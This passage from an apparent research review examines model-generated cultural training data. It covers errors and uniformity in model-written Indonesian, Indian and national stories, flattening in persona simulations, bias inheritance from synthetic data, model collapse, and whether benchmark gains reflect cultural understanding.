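Sampling answers from the first generator reproduces its error, and a million samples would only bring the model closer to 90%. Using the generator's most likely answer increases the error from 30 points to 40. Using the survey's majority answer produces exactly the same training data, which leaves out the 40% who disagree, so the researcher gains nothing from the survey in this case.

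With the second generator, the survey does help, because the majority answer corrects the model's error about which answer is most common. But the resulting model is 40 points from the true share, while a model trained on sampled answers would be only 30 points away. The model trained on the majority answer would therefore do better on a test of the most common answer but worse on a test that compares the shares. Only training on the answers of individual respondents gets both right.

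A model's output can improve without survey data if training draws on knowledge the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the first generator's estimate falls from 90% to 70% when the prompt names the country. Training on the answers to that prompt would move the model's estimate to 70% even when the prompt doesn't name the country, which removes two thirds of the error. But naming the country might instead raise the estimate to 97%. As with CultureSPA, the generator's answers alone can't show whether the change was an improvement.

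## How does model-written cultural content differ from what local people write?

Some model-written cultural text is wrong and some is shallow. Even when every item is accurate, the collection is often too uniform. The error rate depends heavily on the language and the model. Better models make fewer errors, but uniformity has proved harder to fix.

### Questions about Indonesia and West Java

Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* They had native speakers and a model write questions from the same list of concepts in Indonesian, the national language, and Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers but very little text for training models.

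They produced 8,953 multiple-choice questions in three ways. Twelve native speakers wrote questions about 750 concepts from food, places, culture, history and everyday activities. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote questions about the same concepts directly in each language. It also adapted questions from an English test to suit Indonesia, and Google's translation software turned these into Sundanese. The researchers then checked samples of the model-made questions and counted any slip as an error, even a typing mistake:

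| Method | Indonesian questions without errors | Sundanese questions without errors | Indonesian answer options without errors | Sundanese answer options without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, from the concept list | 69% | 51% | 93% | 59% |
| Adaptation from English | 75% | 15% | 63% | 39% |

The 69% figure understates the quality of the Indonesian questions from the concept list, since more than half of the faulty ones had only typing or formatting mistakes. The Sundanese errors were more serious. Many sentences weren't fluent, and nearly a third of the sets of answer options contained text in the wrong language, usually Indonesian. These mistakes concern language more than culture, but they make the text a poor model for anyone learning Sundanese from it.

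Adapting from English also caused cultural errors. GPT-4 Turbo sensibly replaced snow with volcanic ashfall, but in a trial run it replaced the bald eagle with *garuda puspa*, a Sundanese creature that doesn't exist. It used the Komodo dragon far more often than any other replacement. Individual questions about Komodo dragons are fine, but too many of them give a dataset a tourist's view of Indonesia.

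Even when the model's questions had no errors, they could be shallow. For the concept *kerupuk*, or crackers, a native speaker asked about *kerupuk rambak*, a local variety, while GPT-4 Turbo produced a question about the usual main ingredient of crackers. Native speakers also used words that never appeared in the model's questions, such as *cimol*, the name of a street snack made from tapioca flour. Their questions contained 8,596 distinct words, compared with 6,677 in the model's, but they also wrote about a third more questions, which could account for much of the difference.

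Most models Putri and colleagues tested scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on the native speakers'. The gap was especially large for MistralOrca, a small model trained mainly on English, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's questions required less local knowledge. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's own models.

GPT-4 Turbo answered about 90% of the native speakers' Indonesian questions correctly when given a list of possible answers. Without the list, it got 75 of 100 right, and most of its wrong answers were too general. It could therefore identify many local details that it didn't include when writing its own questions, so a lack of facts doesn't fully explain why those questions were shallow.

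### Stories that native speakers accept as their own

Newer models did better in a similar comparison, *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025). Six models wrote five-sentence stories in Sundanese and Javanese, as did two native speakers of each language. Two native speakers then rated 50 stories from each source. The table shows the share of these stories that both raters accepted and the number of distinct words in each source's full collection.

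| Writer | Stories per language | Correct (Sundanese / Javanese) | Culturally relevant (Sundanese / Javanese) | Distinct words (Sundanese / Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 594 / 529 | 100% / 100% | 96% / 66% | 4,693 / 3,497 |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 80% / 96% | 96% / 68% | 3,444 / 3,073 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,000 | 86% / 92% | 92% / 74% | 3,898 / 3,104 |
| Mixtral | 1,000 | 0% / 0% | 4% / 6% | 4,584 / 4,215 |

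GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched native speakers on cultural relevance. This is good evidence that a strong model can write acceptable cultural text in a language with little training data. However, the models had some help from people, including a list of cultural topics and 50 example stories translated and adapted by hand. The yes-or-no rating is also a poor measure of depth. A story can count as relevant because it mentions *gudeg*, a jackfruit dish from Yogyakarta, even if any guidebook would mention the dish.

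The native speakers used more distinct words than GPT-4o or Claude, even though they wrote little more than half as many stories. The ratings don't capture this difference. Yet on a measure of variety within short stretches of text, GPT-4o scored 0.82 for Sundanese and the native speakers 0.84. Individual GPT-4o stories therefore seem varied enough, but they repeat one another. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee good stories either. Mixtral, an older open model, had one, but many of its words were foreign, and none of its stories in the sample were correct.

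In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 people from 71 places across India to mark problems in 540 model-written stories about their own areas. Six models wrote the stories, which were about 1,000 words each and so left more room for mistakes than shorter texts. The readers found problems in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story. These included faulty grammar and logic, and the English stories averaged only 0.8 cultural inaccuracies. The readers were asked to look for problems and saw no human-written stories for comparison, so it isn't clear how much lower the figure would be for a human writer.

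The researchers distinguish false details from clichés and oversimplifications. One story contains a false detail in which a wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. Another repeats a cliché by calling filter coffee a staple of every South Indian household, although many people there prefer tea. A third oversimplifies by using the general term *rangoli* for wedding decorations that people in Kolkata call *alpana*. One reader summed up the general impression: "I would say the writer is not from India."

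A stronger model made fewer errors. Stories by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned 87 culture-specific items on average, such as foods, clothes and rituals, and misrepresented 4.5% of them. Aya 32B, an open multilingual model, mentioned 70 and misrepresented 11.4%. Readers rated Gemini's stories 4.1 out of 5 for relatability and Aya's 2.7.

But few cultural errors can also be a sign of shallow text. In the Indian languages with the least training data, stories had about four times as many total problems as in English, mostly because the language was poor. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 to 0.4 because these stories contained fewer cultural details that could be wrong.

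Bhagat and colleagues also turned the errors in the stories into direct questions. On average, the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages, so the researchers attribute most of the errors to a failure to use existing knowledge. These averages probably overstate how often a model could answer questions about its own errors, because models that hadn't made a given error were also asked about it.

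### A village festival in every country

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) looked for uniformity in plots. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, or 11,800 in total. They asked for a "1500 word potential" story and specified only a nationality, such as Norwegian or Angolan.

The same plot recurred across the stories. A woman lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city. The community has lost touch with its traditions, or a developer threatens it. She organises a festival or similar event, and the community revives. In one story for Ghana, young villagers are absorbed in their smartphones until the main character holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. The stories contain almost no romance. Soldiers appear in some of the Palestinian stories,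 but the villagers mostly respond with murals, poetry and tree planting.

National symbols make the stories look different from one another. The Norwegian ones have fjords, and nearly all the Palestinian ones have an olive tree. The symbols also repeat in the titles. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train".

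Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Bergen, noticed that some of the Norwegian details are unrealistic. Freya, a common name for the heroine, is very rare in Norway today, and deep pine forests seldom stand next to fjords. The plot isn't typically Norwegian either. Askeladden, the hero of the country's best-known folktales, leaves his family, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

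A Norwegian woman could well go home and organise a festival, so the plot doesn't make any single story false. But the collection misrepresents Norway because so few of its stories have a different plot, which a reader who checks one story at a time would miss.

The study used one small model and one short prompt, and a request for "a Norwegian story" invites national symbols. People given the same request might also write about fjords, but the study includes no such stories for comparison. The researchers closely read the stories for four nationalities and sampled many others, so they can't give the exact share that follows the common plot. Methods for making training data usually vary the prompt with hundreds of seeds, which should reduce repetition.

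### Models that speak as members of a group

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested role-play like CulturePark's for 16 American identities, including Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. They recruited 3,200 people. Some answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. They compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023.

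*Misportrayal* means that a model's answers sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. To test for it, Wang and colleagues applied six measures of similarity to each of the four models, which gives 24 comparisons per identity. On the question of what life in America is like for the group, the models' answers for a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. The comparisons overlap, so they are not 24 separate pieces of evidence. On political questions, the answers for a White person were closer to the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, so misportrayal also depends on the topic.

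In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 plays a person with impaired vision and mentions not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person has no obvious reason to bring this up, though a sighted person might imagine that blindness matters here. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to the training text, which rarely states who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" therefore appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by people who aren't blind. The same is probably true of "Jordanians" in English text, much of which is written by people who aren't Jordanian.

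*Flattening* means that a model's answers for a group vary less than its members' answers. All four models flattened nearly every group on nearly every measure. For example, a set of 100 answers from GPT-4 typically fell into only three of five possible categories. This figure is somewhat uncertain because GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers while people sorted their own, but measures of the text itself also showed flattening.

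The researchers attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a perfectly trained model would reproduce the rare answers too. Later training to give answers that people prefer may matter more, which would fit the finding that answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially flat.

Two simple remedies helped only partly. Using a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made GPT-4's wording more varied, but the model began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

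Models can exaggerate how a group differs from others while making its members sound alike. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared self-descriptions that five models wrote for invented people from different groups. The descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic people contained more words that set their group apart and varied less in meaning.

### Do more detailed personas help?

A common reply is that these prompts contain too little detail. A *persona*, a description of an invented person for the model to play, can include an age, a job, beliefs and habits as well as a nationality. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that simulated personalities become closer to human ones as personas become more detailed and realistic.

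Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, tested whether personas also preserve the differences between countries. Four open models each played 300 people per country and answered questions from the WVS for six countries and from a personality test for three. For each question, the researchers measured how far a country's distribution of answers, $p_c$, lies from the average distribution across countries, $\bar{p}$. They averaged this divergence over all countries and questions and compared it with the same figure for real respondents:

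$$\text{CDP} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{average } D_{\text{JS}}(p_c \parallel \bar{p}) \text{ for the model}}{\text{average } D_{\text{JS}}(p_c \parallel \bar{p}) \text{ for people}}$$

$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that don't overlap. A CDP below 100% means flattening between countries, and a value above 100% means caricature.

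| What the model received | CDP |
|---|---|
| Only the country | 184–501% |
| A one-line persona, moved to the country and then expanded | 44–99% |
| A detailed persona with traits, beliefs and habits | 14–59% |

The percentages overstate the distortion because CDP grows roughly with the square of the differences. When the researchers enlarged the real differences by half, CDP rose to between 231% and 254%. By that standard, 501% corresponds to differences a little over twice their real size.

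The high values for country-only prompts may also come from too little variation within countries. If every simulated person in one country answers 3 on a five-point scale and everyone in another answers 4, the averages are one point apart, but the divergence is large because the answers don't overlap. Real answers are more spread out, so they overlap even when the averages are further apart.

Detailed personas matched each country's real answers most closely in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire, but they also reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight. A researcher who chose a method by the usual measure of accuracy would therefore often choose the one that makes countries most alike. Detailed personas had this effect partly because their personal details were drawn from the same list for every country, so an invented Kenyan was as likely as an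 invented German to have any given job or belief.

Realistic details for each country would probably help, but they need a source. The most convincing result in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* relied on detailed data about real people. When a model writes the persona, it can add stereotypes. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models wrote personas to match answers to a personality test. When the answers indicated extreme psychoticism, a trait linked to hostility and coldness, several models made far more of the personas LGBTQ+ or non-binary.

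### Stronger models and local languages

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) gives the best evidence on whether stronger generators solve the problem. It uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. The researchers had four leading models from 2025 and 2026 estimate the average rating in each society. For each of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, they compared how much the estimates and the survey ratings varied across societies, and checked whether the models gave high and low ratings to the right societies.

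| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Average correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

All four models made societies look more than twice as similar as they are. The low correlations are just as serious, because they mean that scaling up the estimated differences would often exaggerate the wrong ones. GPT-5.4 did no better than the earlier GPT-5, but the comparison isn't exact because the two ran with different reasoning settings.

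These results are consistent with the high CDP values for country-only prompts. Eriksson and colleagues asked models for a society's average rating, while Chae and colleagues had models play individual people and compared the full spread of their answers. A generator can underestimate the differences between averages and still make each country's people too much alike.

The survey isn't nationally representative, and about 70% of the participants were students. This doesn't explain the poor results, though. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about students specifically, its correlation with the students' ratings was only 0.30.

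The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, a generator is most likely to make mistakes about norms that people rarely write down.

Prompts in the local language helped somewhat. In a test with 16 societies, they closed between 22% and 69% of the gap in spread, depending on the model, and raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. But the prompt's language doesn't identify a society when several share it. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference when prompted in either English or Arabic.

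Switching to another company's model may not help much either. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what people in nine countries call important in their culture with what three models emphasise when they describe it. The models' errors correlated with one another at about 0.97, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared "tourist gaze".

That number is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers counted which of 11 topics, such as food or architecture, appeared in each answer. The models' long descriptions covered most topics about equally, which would give each one about 9% of the mentions. In people's short answers, architecture and physical spaces made up 45%. Any two models that cover all the topics evenly will therefore have nearly the same errors, even if they describe Japan or Brazil differently. The study of everyday norms offers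 better evidence of shared weaknesses, since its four models estimated largely the same kinds of behaviour well and the same kinds badly.

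## Does training on it pass the generator's biases to the next model?

Training on generated data can strengthen a model's biases, but in the main cultural experiment the changes in score were small, and some were improvements. The experiment is from *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of human survey answers and its own answers, and varied the proportion of model answers. One of them, Jindong Wang, also co-wrote the papers on CultureLLM and CulturePark.

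### One survey question, six kinds of prompt

Li and colleagues measure bias inheritance against the *bias ratio*, the generated share of the training set. If $D_o$ is the human data and $D_a$ the generated data, it is

$$\gamma = \frac{|D_a|}{|D_o \cup D_a|}$$

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on cultural data in which the model itself had written 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the examples. The cultural training set had 2,833 examples, so at 50% the model had written about 1,417 of them. The human examples came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from the WVS and the Pew surveys, with the average answer treated as correct. The experiment covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture.

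Six kinds of prompt produced the generated examples:

| Kind of bias | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | It is a person influenced by Spanish culture |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | It is a 20-year-old woman influenced by Arabic culture |
| Contextual, implicit | Its name is María |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | Person A is influenced by Spanish culture, person B by Arabic culture |
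| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, with an age and a gender for each person |
| Contrastive, implicit | Only the names of person A and person B |

With a contextual prompt, the model answers the survey question in its role. With a contrastive prompt, it decides which of two people agrees more with a statement, such as the one about making one's parents proud. That comparison could be made from the survey's average for each culture, but the training data contain the model's guess instead.

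The word "biased" describes how the researchers prompted for these data; nobody checked each answer for bias. The simplest prompt is much like the one in CultureSPA, so the results are most relevant to methods in which a model supplies the cultural answers. They are less relevant to CultureLLM, because all of its answers come from the survey. Its training set still has a ratio of 91% by this definition, since GPT-4 reworded 500 of the 550 examples.

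### Better on hate speech, worse on misogyny

The researchers tested the trained models on 16 public test sets with 16,980 items. They separated tasks only loosely tied to bias (such as detecting hate speech, offensive language, vulgarity and spam) from tasks directly tied to it (such as detecting misogyny, homophobia, insults and social bias).

On the loosely tied tasks, scores generally rose when 10% or 20% of the training data was generated, and for Spanish culture they rose even at 50%. On the directly tied tasks, scores fell even when the share of generated data was low, and kept falling as it grew. Li and colleagues suggest that a little generated data helps a model generalise, but that biased answers make it worse at recognising hostility towards particular groups.

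Both effects are small. The charts for each culture span only two to four points of F1 on a 0–100 scale. The grouping is also rough. For Chinese culture, each group contains a single test, and the "gain" in the loosely tied group is in spam detection. One of the Spanish tests in the loosely tied group consists of tweets that other researchers collected to study misogyny.

The total number of examples appears to have stayed at 2,833 throughout. If so, the model was trained on half as many human answers at a ratio of 50% as at 0%, which may be why its scores fell. Training a model on 1,417 human answers alone would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer human answers. That can hardly explain the losses at 5%, though, because nearly all the human answers were still included.

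### Stories about Fatima and Juan

The trained models also wrote stories about characters with names typical of each culture, such as Fatima or Juan. The researchers calculated what share of the adjectives about a character's status, beliefs and warmth were negative. This share rose for Arabic culture when 20% or 50% of the training data was model-generated, but fell for Spanish culture at every ratio.

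This pattern would fit a model that strengthens the associations it already has. Li and colleagues suspect that Llama's original training text portrayed Spanish characters more favourably. The Arabic result is much less certain than the Spanish one. Its p-value is 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, while the Spanish p-value is less than one in a million. Negative adjectives are also a crude measure of prejudice, because a sympathetic story about hardship needs some.

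The generator's own wrong answers are a possible cause. When Llama answered survey questions in a cultural role, it chose the human answer at most about 60% of the time, and less often for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. The Arabic training data therefore contained more wrong answers. But scores on the directly tied tasks fell for all four cultures, so the number of wrong answers can't fully explain the drop.

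### A warning, a mask and a new loss

Li and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the inherited bias. One puts a sentence before each generated example to warn that the text may contain bias. Another masks words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder, so that the model can't link the answer to a group. The third adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_o}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_a}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2$$

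Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's last-layer embedding of a question $x$ with its answer $y$. $P_o$ is the distribution of the human examples, and $P_a$ is the distribution of the generated ones. The term is large when the average embeddings of the two sets are far apart, so training brings them closer together.

| Method | Where it helped most | Where it helped little |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sentence | Recognising professions from biographies; recommending salaries | Stories about characters from different cultures |
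| Masking | Cultural classification with 5% generated data | Open-ended tasks with a high share of generated data |
| Matching loss | Comparisons between two people; recommending salaries | Survey answers given in a cultural role |

No method did well on the simplest cultural prompt, in which the model answers as a person influenced by a given culture. With this prompt, the human and generated examples contain the same question and differ only in the chosen option. Their embeddings are almost identical, as with "pride" and "vanity" in CultureLLM, so there is very little for the matching loss to correct.

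Masking leaves the wrong answer in the data but removes the label that limited it to Arabs. A warning can help only if the model can work out what the bias is, which requires the knowledge it lacked when it gave the wrong answer. On the cultural classification tasks, average F1 scores with and without these methods were all within about one point of each other. Li and colleagues conclude that changes to fine-tuning are not enough for subtle biases and that developers also need to generate the data more carefully.

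### Models that shifted the other way

The cultural results come from Llama alone. The researchers tested other models only for gender bias, using short biographies of people in professions such as nursing and architecture.

After training on a mixture of human and generated biographies, Llama recommended higher salaries for everyone, but it raised men's more than women's. Four of Alibaba's Qwen models did the same, and the pay gap was generally wider in the larger ones. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women after training on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated. It also chose women for jobs more often, although it had already chosen them about three quarters of the time or more. A small DeepSeek model also shifted towards women.

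These reversals are compatible with bias inheritance if each model strengthens the leaning it already has. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's leaning to earlier training for fairness. If so, a generator of cultural data that avoids any unflattering statement about a country could pass on that habit instead of a hostile stereotype. Li and colleagues did not test this.

The results for recognizing professions are less clear. Llama was initially several points more accurate on women's biographies than on men's. It then became more accurate on men's and less accurate on women's, so the gap in accuracy narrowed, although the researchers describe it as wider.

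Training on generated biographies affected cultural bias as well as gender bias. When Llama had to choose one of eight equally qualified candidates by name, it picked Arabic names less often and Spanish names more often after this training. This happened even when the biographies came from the neutral prompt, which asked only for the biography of, say, a dentist. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that social bias can pass to a trained model through text that looks harmless.

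### Human answers can narrow a model too

Not every loss of variety comes from the generator. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on the WVS answers of real people, 20 from each of 14 countries. The models then answered as other respondents, with their country, age, education and similar details in the prompt. For each model $M$, the researchers measured how much the answers of people from different countries differed:

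$$\text{Diversity} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}\left[1 - S\big(M(q \mid p_i, c_i),\, M(q \mid p_j, c_j)\big)\right], \qquad c_i \neq c_j$$

Here $p_i$ is a person from country $c_i$, $q$ is a question, and $S$ is the similarity of two answers. On a four-option scale, "agree" and "strongly agree" are one step apart out of a possible three, so the pair contributes one third.

Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards, even though their answers then matched individual respondents' answers more often. The fine-tuned models had mostly learned to give the most common answer. On average, they used little more than one of the options for a question, while people used 3.61.

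This is worse than the invented example with 1,000 answers suggests, where a model trained on individual answers learned the true split of opinion. The researchers may have recorded only each model's most likely answer, in which case a model that had correctly learned a 60–40 split would say "agree" every time. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that fine-tuning tends towards simple solutions and squeezes cultural differences into a small part of the network. Under either explanation, a model trained on perfectly accurate survey answers can still give similar answers for Nigerians and New Zealanders.

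Training on human text doesn't always narrow a model's output. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on free-form answers to general questions. They measured variety by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. The original 8B model had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own answers. On the answers of its fine-tuned versions, the figure was 1.26 after training on its own text, 1.38 after training on text from four models, and 2.68 after training on human text. Using several generators kept the output a little broader, but human text made a far larger difference. The questions weren't about culture, however, and unusual wording can still carry a familiar stereotype.

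### Five rounds of training

A trained model can generate the next model's training data. Li and colleagues repeated their gender experiment for five rounds, each with an even mixture of generated biographies and fresh human-written ones. Even so, the pay gap widened from round to round, and the model chose fewer and fewer candidates with Arabic names. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the cultural experiment, so nobody knows whether answers about Jordan would drift in the same way.

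*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports a similar test on a very small Qwen model, in which each new version was trained on biographies that the previous version had completed. The test measured how unequally the model recognised the professions of men and women, and the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five.

Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed in the first round but had fallen from 42% to 32% by the fifth, so the bias grew before the general damage became obvious. Perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement mainly shows that the generated biographies became more predictable. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gap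 rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5, by which time the model was scoring no better than chance on MMLU. The experiment tested only gender bias, and only in English.

### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the general decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. In the early stage, a model loses rare content. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

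Rare content can vanish by chance, even if the generator has no bias at all. If a custom appears in a share $q$ of a generator's texts, the probability that it is missing from a dataset of $M$ texts is

$$(1-q)^M.$$

A dataset of 500 texts has about a 61% chance of missing a custom that appears in one text in 1,000. A model trained only on a dataset that misses the custom cannot learn it, and neither can its successors.

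Opinions can disappear in the same way. Suppose 60% of people agree with a norm, and each model perfectly learns the proportions in a limited sample of the previous model's answers. The share who agree drifts at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. Shumailov and colleagues show that an answer's chance of taking over equals its original share. The majority view would therefore have a 60% chance of becoming the only view, and the minority view a 40% chance.

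Developers rarely throw away all their earlier data. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on generated text but kept 10% of the original text in each round, its performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the data, adding each round's output to the original set. Their language models got no worse, whereas models trained only on the latest output did.

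A simple linear model shows why. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the output of any one round is a shrinking part of the whole, and round $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$ as much. The total stays bounded because

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

Keeping the original data also preserves its errors. The "real" text in the language experiment was itself a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer who kept a first set of generated answers about Nigeria would similarly prevent further drift but preserve the stereotypes in that set.

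A model can also lose details while its average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same test on models that generate pictures of faces. With accumulated data, the faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

Later results seem to contradict each other. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the harm generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says even a small share can cause collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data is enough to prevent collapse in well-behaved models, but not in all models. In *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), training remains stable as long as the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold.

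Much of the disagreement about model collapse is over its definition. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. A model that settles at a slightly higher error than one trained on human data has collapsed under some of them but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly rely on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data. But they take the loss of rare content seriously, and note that it can affect marginalised groups most.

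### Why small cultures have more to lose

Text about a small community is rare in any general dataset, and text about its less common customs is rarer still. A model can lose its knowledge of these customs with almost no effect on its average score. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that cultural references missing from generated text could be lost permanently as developers retrain models on that text.

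Small communities also have less human text to dilute what models write. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, expect generated text to grow faster than human text in such communities, because generating text is cheap and collecting human data is expensive. If people have published 10,000 pages in one language and 10 million in another, adding 10,000 generated pages to each makes half of the first collection synthetic but only 0.1% of the second. Yet avoiding generated text may make a community even less visible in the training data.

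There is little direct evidence so far. Jarvis and colleagues mixed generated sentences with human ones in several languages and used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, to measure how predictable the text was. The text became more predictable in every language, and the languages became harder to tell apart by this measure. But the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which have far more text online than most of the world's languages. The researchers call the test preliminary and acknowledge the opposing view that models may stabilise after some generations if enough human data remains, which is hardest to ensure for communities with the least text.

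## Do higher test scores show better cultural behaviour?

Higher test scores don't reliably show better cultural behaviour. A score can rise because a model has learned to answer in the required format, or because the test questions came from a model that tends to give similar answers. When other researchers trained newer models on CultureLLM's data, the results were mixed, and much of the improvement they found seems to have had little to do with culture.

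### Ten versions of a model, each tested on ten cultures

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda and colleagues repeated CultureLLM's experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, all open models from 2024. They used CultureLLM's survey data and the same 59 test sets for offensive language, hate speech and similar tasks. They trained ten versions of each model, one for each of CultureLLM's nine cultures and one for Greek culture.

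They then tested every version on every culture. If the training teaches something specific to Korea, the Korean version should do better on the Korean tests than the Arabic or Spanish version does. The researchers measure this with a score called C-DIST. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the F1 score that the version trained on culture $i$ gets on the tests for culture $j$. For $n$ cultures,

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

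Each fraction compares a version's score on its own culture with the best score that any version got there. Here is an invented example with two cultures:

| | Arabic tests | Korean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic version | 40 | 45 |
| Korean version | 50 | 60 |

The Arabic version scores 40 and the best Arabic score is 50, so its ratio is 0.8. The Korean version has the best Korean score, 60, so its ratio is 1. C-DIST is the average of the two ratios, 0.9. It would be 1 if each version had the best score on its own culture.

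C-DIST would also be 1 if all the versions had identical scores, for example if the training had no effect. A high C-DIST is therefore only weak evidence that the training specialised the models, though a low one is evidence that it failed to. Qwen's versions scored 0.92, perhaps because the training changed Qwen so little.

The instruction-tuned Llama, which Meta had already trained to follow users' requests, scored 0.76. The paper's tables show that versions trained on the wrong culture averaged 0.72 of the best score, so training on the right culture added only about 0.04. Just two versions, the Chinese and the Spanish, scored highest on their own culture.

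The Spanish version performed best on eight of the ten cultures, including Arabic, Bengali and Turkish. Its training answers are averages for Mexico and Argentina, so they can hardly contain information about Turkish insults. Something other than cultural knowledge must have helped it, which suggests that offensive-language detection may be a poor measure of cultural understanding.

### Better answers or better formatting?

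Adilazuarda and colleagues also counted invalid answers, in which a model didn't follow the instructions or wrote nonsense. In some of the published examples, the model repeated the post instead of labelling it. The table shows the average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of invalid answers before and after training on the survey data. The paper gives two slightly different starting figures for invalid answers from Gemma and Qwen.

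| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Invalid before | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 23.77 | 27.21 | 20.12% | 14.68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.00 | 27.98 | 21.20% | 10.82% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 40.43 | 39.22 | 12–13% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 49.13 | 48.49 | 7–9% | 0% |

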